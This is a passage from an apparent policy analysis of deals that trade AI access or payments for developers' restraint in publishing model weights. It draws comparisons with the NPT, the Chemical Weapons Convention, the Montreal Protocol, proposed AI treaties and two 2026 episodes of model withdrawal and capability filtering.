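In the model, the two sides would agree at once if the buyer had to negotiate, so an institution with a standing budget and a duty to respond to offers might avoid some of the delay. Harstad also compares buying conservation outright with renting it, and finds that renting suits a good that would be expensive for the buyer to guard. Weights fit that description, because a government that bought an AI model could never be sure it had every copy. Regular payments for continued restraint therefore seem more practical than a single purchase.

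### How much leverage an AI holdout would have

Having more sellers helps a buyer of virus samples, who needs a deal with only one of them, but not a buyer of AI restraint, who needs a deal with all of them. The table shows how much this matters if each country or developer independently agrees with probability 0.9.

| Number of possible sources or developers | Chance of getting at least one virus sample | Chance that no developer stays out |
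|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 81% |
| 5 | 99.999% | 59% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 35% |

A virus provider loses most of its leverage once there is a second source, whereas an additional AI developer doesn't reduce the leverage of the others. Five essential developers could even prevent a deal by demanding too much. If each demanded a quarter of what universal restraint was worth, the total would be 125% of its value, and the buyer would do better to refuse them all.

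Jehiel and colleagues show how an owner can profit from this kind of harm. Suppose one customer would pay $10 million for a weapon, and two other countries would each suffer $30 million in damage if the customer got it. The owner could collect up to $60 million from those countries for not selling. The study's main example is Ukraine, which received American and Russian help as it gave up Soviet nuclear weapons.

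The calculation assumes that the owner can commit not to sell after being paid, and that there is a single object only one buyer can own. A developer can copy its weights in minutes and publish them years later, so its promise is worth less than the model implies. The countries at risk may also each wait for another to pay. *Negative Externalities May Cause Delay in Negotiation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1995) found that harm to third parties can delay a sale, and Harstad attributes the delay to this kind of waiting.

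The theory implies that a capable AI holdout has more leverage than most pathogen providers, but only if its threat to release its model is believable. A state whose own hospitals and banks would be exposed to attacks might not want to release the model even if it received nothing. The other side would also have to believe that a deal would end the threat. Similarly, the Carnegie Endowment (2018), an American foreign policy institute, says that rivals may offer concessions to a country that uses its nuclear programme as a bargaining chip, but only with an assurance that it will give up the weapons. Offering a deal could also encourage threats that would not otherwise be made.

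Few actors can build frontier models, so few could claim access in exchange for restraint. A severe outbreak, by contrast, can start almost anywhere, so even a poor country may briefly hold the only samples of a new virus. Most countries will never have a frontier model to withhold, so they would have less leverage in AI talks than they have at WHO, unless they controlled something else developers needed, such as minerals or electricity.

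A holdout's position weakens in some respects as its models age. A developer that waits a year to publish may attract far less attention, and if somebody else has released an equally dangerous model in the meantime, it has nothing left to trade. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so three years later, even if better models exist, unless defences have improved. And a developer that stays near the frontier has something new to bargain with in each generation of models.

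Sanctions would have a more direct effect, because they reduce the value of the outside option. In the earlier example, the developer refused when the chance of delivery was 0.5, since the deal was worth $30 million and publishing was worth $50 million. If sanctions cut the value of publishing to $25 million, the developer would accept, even if the governments were no more trustworthy and offered nothing more.

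A rule like KEI's could achieve this by closing large markets to any developer that published a dangerous model. It would put significant pressure on a company with foreign customers, but much less on a state-funded laboratory that gives its models away. The American threat to withdraw health aid was powerful because the recipients had few alternatives. A state with its own chips, engineers and domestic market could withstand more pressure. Sanctions also have to work before a model is released, because afterwards they can only punish the developer.

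A holdout's bargaining strength also depends on when the parties negotiate. Bas and Coe, who study deals to stop nuclear programmes, find that agreement is most likely when a programme has barely begun or seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, although the threat of immediate conflict makes it easier to enforce. A state that expects a generous late offer will refuse an early one and continue its programme.

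An AI developer could reason in the same way. Two years before it can train a dangerous model, it might accept modest benefits, but it would give up the chance to ask for much more later. Governments could try to keep it from holding out by announcing that they will never improve the early offer. This would work only if the developer believed they would still refuse to offer more once the model was finished.

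## Treaties that offered benefits in return for restraint

The pathogen agreements reward countries for sharing, but three other treaties are closer to an access-for-restraint deal because they offered benefits to countries that gave something up. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, most countries promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and could expect help with nuclear power. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 bans chemical weapons and promises its members cooperation in chemistry. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and since 1991 richer members have paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes.

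Benefits clearly helped bring countries into the Montreal Protocol, where they covered a known cost and were combined with trade penalties for countries that did not join. Security and pressure seem to have mattered more than benefits in the two weapons treaties.

| | NPT | CWC | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| What countries gave up | Nuclear weapons, except for five states that already had them | Chemical weapons, including existing stocks | Making and using ozone-depleting chemicals |
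| What they could expect in return | Cooperation on peaceful nuclear technology | Cooperation and trade in chemistry | Payment of extra costs, technical help and ten more years to comply |
| Length of the talks | About three years, 1965–1968 | About 12 years, 1980–1992 | Six years, 1981–1987, and three more to agree on payments |
| How others check | International inspectors | International inspectors | National reports and measurements of the atmosphere |
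| What happened | Nine states now have nuclear weapons | Members destroyed all declared stocks by 2023, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining | Countries have phased out more than 99% of the chemicals |

### Nuclear power in return for giving up the bomb

The NPT lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons, and forbids all other members to have them. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and calls for the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

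Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that members do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) point out that the agency cannot itself punish a country. Its board can only refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

Developing countries have complained for decades that the benefits of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are small. Article IV doesn't oblige any particular country to supply a reactor, and the IAEA's technical help depends on voluntary contributions. Exporters have also restricted the most sensitive technology since the 1970s, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs. Suppliers often have the least trust in the members that most want such a plant.

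The suppliers have some reason to be cautious. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium made in a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful use. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced military threats. Countries that already wanted a bomb may have sought more help, so the finding doesn't prove that the help caused the programmes, but it gives little support to the idea that the help produced restraint.

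India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all built nuclear weapons. Each had hostile neighbours, and cheaper electricity was a poor substitute for a weapon that might deter an invasion. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their ban on nuclear trade with countries that don't accept full inspections. India therefore obtained much of the access to civilian nuclear technology that Article IV offers without giving up its weapons, which weakened the case for joining.

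North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, after the Soviet Union promised it power reactors that were never built. In 1993 it announced that it would leave, then suspended its withdrawal. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. The freeze lasted until the agreement collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. By then the reactors were far behind schedule. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty requires only three months' notice of withdrawal, and North Korea kept the knowledge and equipment it had acquired as a member.

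The benefits may have secured the eight-year freeze, which had some value. But each side could say that the other had failed to deliver, and no neutral body held the reactors or the fuel in the meantime.

The party providing the benefits can also be the one that leaves. In 2015, Iran accepted tight limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. As Wasil and colleagues recount, the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied. Iran then gradually stopped observing the limits. The American government had changed since 2015 and the new one judged the deal too weak, and Iran had no way to penalise it for leaving.

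Security better explains much of the restraint that did occur. Japan and West Germany could have built nuclear weapons but had American protection. South Korea began a weapons programme in the early 1970s, and the United States threatened to withdraw both military support and help with nuclear power. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975. Because the United States made both threats together, the case can't show how much the nuclear help mattered, but South Korea probably cared more about the alliance because it faced a threat from North Korea.

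In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. That is a considerable success for non-proliferation, though Kennedy's fear is not a reliable estimate of what would have happened without the treaty.

### Cooperation in chemistry

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not make, keep or use chemical weapons and had to destroy any they owned. Article XI promises them the fullest possible exchange of chemicals, equipment and scientific information for peaceful purposes. The treaty took effect in 1997 and has 193 members.

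The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and oversees the destruction of stocks. A member can also demand a challenge inspection of another member at short notice, and the target can't refuse. No member used this power in the treaty's first 25 years.

Wasil and colleagues list the OPCW's support for peaceful chemistry among the benefits that encourage countries to take part. They don't test whether any country joined because of it, and the distribution of chemical weapons suggests this support mattered little. Russia and the United States owned more than nine-tenths of the declared stocks. Both had large chemical industries, so they were more likely to provide technical cooperation than to need it. They also had nuclear weapons, so they could give up chemical ones without losing their main deterrent.

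The United States and other countries did help with destruction by paying for part of Russia's programme, including a large plant in Siberia. This funding was separate from Article XI. It was closer to the Montreal approach, because the donors paid for a specific task that Russia had agreed to do but had difficulty affording.

The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members, which probably influenced some countries' decisions to join. American chemical companies urged the Senate to ratify it partly because they feared losing exports. Developing countries complained that a group of exporters kept additional controls on sales to other members, despite Article XI.

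Syria is the clearest case of a state joining the Chemical Weapons Convention under pressure. It joined in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus, when the United States was threatening air strikes and Russia offered a diplomatic way out. Technical cooperation played no part in the decision. Syria gave up its declared stocks but continued to use chemical weapons, and the OPCW suspended its voting and other rights in 2021. Russia's veto blocked stronger action in the Security Council. Syria joined and gave up many of its weapons because of the threat of strikes, but the threat did not last long enough to make it comply fully.

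### Paying the extra cost of protecting the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol mainly covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and electronics. The original 1987 agreement required richer countries to halve production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998, and members later brought the full phase-out forward to the end of 1995. Developing countries with low consumption got about ten more years for each step.

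The extra time was not enough to attract most developing countries. *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a study for the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, reports that very few besides Mexico joined before 1990. India and China had almost 40% of the world's people, and as incomes rose, hundreds of millions of them would want refrigerators. Both countries made clear that they would join only with adequate financial help.

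The members agreed in London in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10* requires the fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance for developing countries. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs new equipment anyway, at a cost of $3 million, and equipment that works without CFCs costs $5 million. The fund covers the incremental cost of $2 million, and the factory's owner still pays the $3 million.

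The Fund's Executive Committee decides which costs count. It has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of each group, so neither payers nor recipients can set the amount alone.

The formula also limits what a holdout can demand. In the bargaining models of Jehiel and colleagues, the owner of a dangerous object can charge up to the value of the damage it could cause. India and China could have done enormous damage to the ozone layer, but the members added only $80 million to the Fund's first three-year budget of $160 million to cover the two countries' accession. The budget rose to $510 million for 1994–1996 and $540 million for 1997–1999 as more countries began to phase out the chemicals.

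By 2025 governments had pledged $5.1 billion to the Multilateral Fund, and it had disbursed $3.9 billion, according to the Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. Disbursements averaged about $110 million a year, more than four times what manufacturers pay annually under the PIP Framework. Most of the money went to the countries with the most to give up. The Fund has approved $3.7 billion for countries that used large amounts of the chemicals and only $350 million for those that used little.

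Rich countries have not always paid promptly. Zhao and Ortolano's *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* describes a shortfall of nearly $10 million for eligible projects in December 1994. Some experts thought rich countries had slowed their contributions once developing countries had ratified the treaty. Chinese officials feared the payments might stop altogether, which was one reason they wanted to phase out the chemicals early.

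Funding is still disputed. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, of which $360 million is new and the rest is unspent earlier funding. An expert panel had estimated the need at $1.28–1.75 billion, according to Refindustry's *ABRAVA tracks Montreal Protocol talks affecting Brazil's HVACR sector*.

From the late 1990s, China received much of its money in stages. The Fund approved a plan for a whole industry, such as fire extinguishers, then paid each year's instalment only if China had met that year's target. Neither side therefore had to trust the other with the whole amount. This arrangement resembles the monthly payments to an AI developer in the earlier bargaining example.

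Compliance depends partly on countries' own reports, which often arrive late. By August 1997 only 113 of 161 countries had submitted their figures for 1995. But anyone with the right instruments can also measure the chemicals in the air. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had risen unexpectedly, and the following year others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. In November 2026 the members were discussing a similar gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a greenhouse gas.

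### Whether money or trade limits brought countries in

The protocol also banned trade with non-members. From 1990 members could not import the main CFCs from them, and from 1993 they could not export to them. The protocol later banned imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Members also considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, which would have covered much of the electronics industry.

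Scholars disagree about how much each incentive mattered. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), which compares the ozone and climate agreements, the economist Barrett calls the trade restriction the main incentive and treats the Fund as compensation. Zhao and Ortolano call the Fund the "dominant incentive" for China. The OECD study concludes that nobody can separate the effects.

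South Korea's entry into the Montreal Protocol in 1992 is good evidence that trade limits can persuade countries to join a treaty. The country's CFC production was growing so quickly that it could probably have supplied itself, and early estimates put its cost of switching well above what it could expect from the Multilateral Fund. But it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, mostly to countries that might soon refuse them. In 1993 the members dropped the idea of banning products made with CFCs because inspectors could not detect the chemicals in many of them, so the threat that may have helped to bring South Korea in turned out to be impractical.

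China's case is better evidence that money mattered. Zhao, who interviewed officials in Beijing in 1997, reports that the ministries initially disagreed. The planning commission and the chemical ministry feared for China's growth and its new CFC factories, while the ministry in charge of refrigerator makers wanted to protect exports. They agreed not to sign until the protocol guaranteed financial and technical aid, and China ratified in 1991, a year after the London meeting.

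The timing fits the account given by the Fund's supporters, but the trade bans were also taking effect in those years. Some interviewees worked for the environmental agency, which had gained staff and authority by running the Fund's projects, so they had reason to remember the money as important. For India, Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* mentions both the shrinking export market and the promised payments.

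The disagreement may be partly artificial, because the two incentives can work together when neither would work alone. Suppose a country exports $100 million of refrigerators a year, 40% of them to members of the protocol, and switching to a substitute would cost $50 million.

- With only a trade ban, staying out costs $40 million in lost sales, which is less than the cost of switching.
- With only a fund that pays $30 million, the country still has to spend $20 million and gains no sales by doing so.
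- With both, joining costs $20 million and saves $40 million, so the country joins.

Its accession also makes the ban more costly for every country still outside, because they lose another market. The OECD study describes a similar sequence, in which the Fund brought in India and China and the trade limits then made joining worthwhile for almost every other country.

Barrett writes that members never imposed the trade restrictions, which is hard to reconcile with the start dates the OECD study gives for the bans. Barrett probably means that members rarely had to use them against a country that mattered. Threats are less credible when carrying them out would hurt the countries making them, but other governments believed this one because enforcing the restrictions would also have protected the members' own industries by stopping production from moving abroad.

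### How much the substitutes mattered

Both incentives worked more easily because substitutes for CFCs became available. In 1986 DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, announced that it could have alternatives on the market within about five years if it had enough reason to make them. Chemical companies could therefore expect to sell the replacements as they lost the market for CFCs. Some users also saved money. Texas Instruments saved more than $300,000 a year by redesigning its production to reduce the need for cleaning circuit boards.

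The Montreal Protocol's success looks more inevitable now than it did in the 1980s, when industries argued that there were no affordable alternatives to ozone-depleting chemicals. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* finds that the protocol increased research on and invention of substitutes. The cheap alternatives were therefore partly a result of the agreement, although Barrett considers the starting conditions unusually favourable.

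China had accepted this kind of offer for CFCs, but it held out on methyl bromide, a pesticide without a good substitute. The members added methyl bromide to the protocol in 1992, but ten years later China had still not ratified that amendment, even though it could not get most of the Fund's money for methyl bromide until it did. Its farmers and tobacco growers used the pesticide widely, and its officials weren't sure that alternatives would work in Chinese soils.

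Paying for restraint can also backfire if the payment exceeds the cost. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, factories in developing countries could earn credits by destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant. Barrett cites an estimate that eliminating the gas could have cost less than €100 million, saving €4.6 billion in credits. A factory could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant, which gave it a reason to produce more refrigerant and so more of the gas. An AI developer that could earn more by withholding a model than by selling access to it would have a similar reason to train models just to withhold them.

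### Which of these conditions a limit on open weights would meet

The Montreal Protocol succeeded with few producers, visible conduct, cheap alternatives and penalties for countries that did not join. Three treaties are too few to show which of these conditions was essential. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, covers many chemical companies rather than a few, and its members still destroyed their declared stocks.

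| | Montreal Protocol | Limit on releasing model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes, at first | Yes at the frontier, but others catch up |
| Conduct that others can check | Yes, in the atmosphere | Publication is visible, but theft and private copying may not be |
| Cheap alternatives | Yes, for most uses | Hosted access, for many users |
| Penalties for outsiders | Trade bans | Possible, through chips or market access |

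Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in making advanced AI chips involve only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled nuclear equipment. With so few suppliers, governments could more easily withhold chips from a country that refused to join a treaty, much as the Montreal Protocol's members withheld CFCs. This would limit the country's ability to train new models but wouldn't affect any it had already trained. The threat would also be less credible than the Montreal Protocol's because the sellers would lose revenue.

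Checking compliance is harder than it first appears, because a developer's publication of its weights is easy to see but only happens once the restraint has failed. The ozone layer withstood late compliance, and China's use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals almost doubled between 1986 and 1994 without ruining the Montreal Protocol. But a single release of a dangerous model could do permanent damage, so an AI deal couldn't give latecomers ten years to comply.

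Whether a developer has an alternative to publishing its model weights depends on why it wants to publish them. A company that releases weights to attract customers could offer hosted access instead, as DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs. If publishing would earn it $50 million and hosted access $35 million, the incremental cost of restraint is $15 million, which a fund could plausibly pay. Hosted access is not a substitute for a state that wants models no foreign government can switch off, just as nuclear power was not a substitute for India's bomb. The Montreal approach is therefore promising for commercial developers, but a state that publishes for strategic reasons would probably want a security guarantee or lasting control over its own AI systems.

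## What AI access offers and government conduct show so far

Researchers have proposed several deals that would trade AI access for restraint, but no state or company is publicly known to have offered one on the condition that the recipient keep its own model weights private. Most of the other direct evidence comes from two episodes in 2026. In one, the US government forced a leading developer to withdraw two models for almost three weeks. In the other, a Chinese developer reduced an open-weight model's hacking ability before publishing it, and is not known to have been paid for doing so.

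### What the proposals would exchange

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a coalition led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, keep dangerous models away from non-members, and share the benefits of safe models, especially with poorer members. Recipients could choose among subsidised access, help adapting models to local needs, computing capacity reserved for their users, training and cash. A country that broke the rules could lose its supply of advanced chips and models.

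The coalition could make that threat because, by O'Keefe's account, its likely core members contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Rewards are harder to design because a country that received chips or model weights could leave the coalition and keep them. O'Keefe therefore wants benefits that remain safe even if the recipient defects. Hosted access meets that condition because the provider can end it at any time, but that also means a recipient can't rely on it. O'Keefe also expects competition from China, which might offer technology with fewer conditions.

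Belfield proposes a narrower Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries that follow agreed safeguards could buy large numbers of the most advanced chips. Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile because each generation is soon out of date. A buyer would therefore have to keep following the safeguards to remain competitive, much as influenza vaccine makers need new viruses from WHO's network every year. Model weights don't create this dependence, because a country with a copy can run it indefinitely.

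Other researchers would rely more on access to markets. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an international organisation that certifies whole countries based on how they regulate AI. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell chips to those countries. Certification could require a country to write these penalties into its own law, so governments wouldn't need to agree on sanctions each time. The organisation could also monitor companies on behalf of poorer countries that lack their own inspectors, and it or a separate body would share safe AI technology.

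The import ban would be hard to apply to an open-weight model. A customs officer can't tell from a shirt or a circuit board whether its designer used a model from an uncertified country, and a factory in a certified country could have downloaded the same model. The Montreal Protocol's members ran into a similar problem and gave up on banning products made with CFCs. A ban on selling chips would be easier to enforce.

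Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the structure of this regime within six months of a summit, an eighth of the time the PIP Framework took, and to leave the safety standards for later. WHO's members likewise postponed the hardest rules of the Pandemic Agreement.

### Treaties that would limit training

Some proposals would restrict the building of powerful models so that there is nothing dangerous to publish. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

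The United States and China would lead this agreement. Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to join as they come to understand the risks, and suggest offering security and AI infrastructure for permitted uses as further incentives. Countries that still refused could face sanctions. Benefits therefore play a smaller part than in O'Keefe's proposal, although this agreement would require far more restraint.

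The treaty would let people keep using existing models. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, five times the proposed limit. Nobody could legally repeat that training run, but people could still use the copies they had downloaded.

The limit would also have to fall over time. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs ten times the permitted computation today would fit under an unchanged limit in about two years at the slower rate, or in less than seven months at the faster rate. This is why Barnett and Scher's group also want to restrict some AI research.

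*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold if they passed audits, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development when the risk was unacceptable. The paper also reviews earlier proposals, whose thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Since even people who favour an agreement differ by a factor of ten thousand, governments would probably need some time to settle on a number.

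They would also have to decide how the restraint ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Finke recommends a fixed period of restraint, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing it. A country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

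Four months' notice might be enough if a rival still had to build a data centre and train a model. It would be much less useful if a developer already had a finished model, because the developer could publish the weights on the day the notice expired. Other governments could use the time to strengthen their computer systems, but they couldn't prevent the release without a new deal.

The table summarises the main exchanges, including the report by Dennis and colleagues, which sets out options without proposing a single treaty.

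| Proposal | What participants would receive | What they would accept | Whose agreement matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennis and colleagues | AI resources, access to models, or money | Terms of a safety agreement | Leading AI states and companies |
| O'Keefe | A choice of access, computing capacity, training or cash | Safety regulation and limits on spreading dangerous models | The US and its allies in the chip supply chain |
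| Belfield | The right to buy advanced chips | Safeguards on frontier training | Chip-producing states |
| Trager and colleagues | Trade in AI products and chips | National regulation that meets a common standard | States with large markets or control of chips |
| Scher and colleagues | Security and AI infrastructure | A limit on training and some research | The US and China |

None of the five is mainly a reward for keeping weights private, though several would restrict release indirectly. For example, O'Keefe wants rules on whether and how developers may deploy a dangerous model, and those rules could cover publishing its weights.

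### Benefits without power

Most of these offers would share benefits without sharing much power. A country with subsidised access to a model can improve its hospitals or write software more cheaply, but the provider still controls the model. Sharing power would change the relationship between the two countries, for instance by giving the recipient a vote on how the provider uses its strongest systems, or a copy of a model that it could run without supervision. The distinction isn't sharp, because a large and irrevocable payment can also make a country more powerful.

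Benefits may be enough for a country with no prospect of building a frontier model. A state that gave up a serious AI programme would probably also want some power over the provider's systems, to protect itself against a broken promise. A vote or a shared right to shut down the system would be more compatible with a limit on release than an unsupervised copy of the weights would.

Dennis and colleagues describe five challenges for any form of benefit-sharing. It may be redundant if markets spread AI anyway, or intractable if the companies and governments that have to fund it are unwilling. It may increase risks by giving dangerous tools to more people. Geopolitical rivalry may limit what leading states will share, and a powerful state may use the benefits to coerce weaker ones.

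The pathogen record supports the concern about unwilling payers, since companies have largely ignored the voluntary Cali Fund. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading AI state could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to lift the restriction in return for concessions. The pathogen record includes a similar case of possible coercion, intended or not: the United States cut health aid to several African countries and later tied new funding to samples.

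### How little the proposals use the pathogen agreements

No AI proposal appears to examine the pathogen agreements in detail. Belfield comes close in a footnote, treating the Nagoya Protocol as a deal in which poorer countries provide genetic resources in exchange for benefits. Belfield suggests that the public data used to train AI may be equivalent to those resources, and leaves the bargaining power of poorer countries for further research.

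If training data is the equivalent of a virus sample, poorer countries have little to bargain with. Developers have already copied much of the public internet, just as companies can download a published virus sequence. New data in languages with little online text might be worth more, because a developer may have no other source. In either case, the country would be offering to share something, so the comparison doesn't help estimate the value of a promise not to publish a model.

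*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) also cites genetic resources and pandemic products as evidence that benefit-sharing in health tends to fall short of equity, but it doesn't compare particular terms or results. Dennis and colleagues take some inspiration from Gavi and CEPI, which are funding bodies, not exchanges of samples for benefits.

Nuclear agreements are a more common model. O'Keefe and Belfield both draw on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while Trager and colleagues use the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering as models. Nuclear treaties have the advantage of being about restraint, but they divide countries into those that may have a technology and those that may not. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the criticism that a club of advanced states could deepen global inequality in the same way.

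The same review cites Boudreaux's argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower was vulnerable to the other. In the 1940s, the Soviet Union had rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy because it expected the plan to preserve American dominance. If AI follows that pattern, the leading states won't agree to restraint until both feel exposed, which might be after somebody has published a dangerous model.

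### Why open models set the value of promised access

A country deciding whether to accept AI access will compare it with the best model it can already download. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put open models less than a year behind closed ones. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause.

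The last two figures compare countries, but they are still informative about the gap between open and closed models because the leading open-weight model at the start of December 2026 was Chinese, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). That gap may be somewhat larger than the one between the countries, since Chinese companies also keep some models closed.

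Suppose that, after running costs, the best closed model is worth $100 million a year to a country's hospitals, schools and companies, and an open model seven months behind is worth $80 million. Access to the closed model adds only $20 million. If the provider, worried about theft or misuse, offers a year-old model instead, the country can download a better one, so the offer is worth little apart from any free computing time.

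A successful limit on open release would make access more valuable. The best open model would stop improving while closed models kept improving, so after a year the gap would be 19 months instead of seven. Suppose the open model was then worth $50 million a year to the country, and the closed one still $100 million. Access would add $50 million, but $30 million of that would only replace what the country had lost because nobody was publishing newer open models.

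With the deal, the country would be $20 million a year better off if its access arrived and $30 million worse off if it didn't, so it would need a 60% chance of receiving access to break even. This applies even to a country that has no model to withhold and took no part in the negotiations. Limiting open release therefore creates a reason to compensate many more countries than the few that could build a dangerous model, although the other countries would also benefit if the limit prevented a serious attack.

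Even when a model's weights are free, somebody has to pay for the computers that run it. Dennis and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that moderate use of a leading commercial model cost about $18 a month, which was 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices have been falling quickly, but subsidised computing could still help users who can't afford to run an open model. About a third of the world's people also lacked reliable internet access, and without it neither an open model nor a subsidised one would reach them.

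### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) also reports that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

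An executive order the same month had called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but according to Lawfare's analysis, the United States now has a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

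The models were unavailable for 19 days, or about 5.2% of a year. A contract guaranteeing 94% availability over the year would have allowed the interruption, even though availability in June alone was only about 37%. The June figure would matter more to a hospital that had built its records system around one of the models.

The interruption was much shorter than India's halt to vaccine exports in 2021, and it affected only Anthropic's most advanced models. Customers could presumably have switched to an older model or another company's. It also didn't test an access-for-restraint deal, because the government wasn't withholding a benefit it had promised in return for something. One case is too few to estimate how often such orders will occur.

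The withdrawal does show that a government can stop a company from supplying a model even if the company wants to continue. A foreign country could have an excellent contract with the developer and still lose access, as COVAX did when its vaccines couldn't leave India. The sensible precaution would be to keep an open-weight model on local servers as a backup. The withdrawal may therefore have made other countries more reluctant to accept a limit on open release, even though it lasted only weeks.

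The episode is more encouraging for a government trying to contain a dangerous model. Anthropic was able to withdraw the models, but only because it had never published the weights.

American terms have also changed between administrations. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a rule from the last days of the Biden administration that sorted countries into three groups and regulated where companies could sell advanced chips and store advanced model weights. A week before the rule was due to take effect in May 2025, the Trump administration was planning to replace it. A country that had negotiated over its place in those groups would have had to start again.

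### A Chinese developer's partial restraint

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and made the weights public on 4 November. It had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

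Moonshot's removal reduced the score's increase from 57.5 points to 48, or by about a sixth. Anyone can download the model, so by this measure the release still made the public's hacking tools much stronger. Someone with the missing material could also train the model on it later.

Moonshot's decision is still good evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a weaker model for the sake of safety. There is no public sign that anyone compensated the company for doing so. It may have wanted to protect its reputation, reassure foreign customers or avoid trouble with regulators, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered. The commercial cost seems to have been small, since Kimi K3.1 Pro led Raschka's comparison of open-weight models a month later.

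This suggests that developers might accept much less in return for partial restraint than for a promise not to publish at all. A developer that removes dangerous material keeps most of the users and attention that come with an open release. Governments can also test the result, but they would have to do so before publication, because afterwards it would be too late to act on a disappointing score. The danger is that governments would reward developers for precautions they would have taken anyway.

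Filtering also won't work equally well for every risk. A developer may be able to leave out detailed weapons material without much effect on ordinary users. Hacking is harder to separate from useful work, because the skills a model needs to find a weakness in a program also help it repair one. An 81% score after the removal fits that explanation, although it could also mean Moonshot missed some of the material.

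### Whether current offers ask for closed weights

Existing offers of AI access have purposes other than restraint. Dennis and colleagues describe an American partnership that pledged $100 million in 2024 to help developing countries use AI, and a Chinese initiative that promises shared benefits and support for infrastructure. Both may win the providing country diplomatic support and customers. Dennis and colleagues do not describe either country asking recipients to keep their own models closed.

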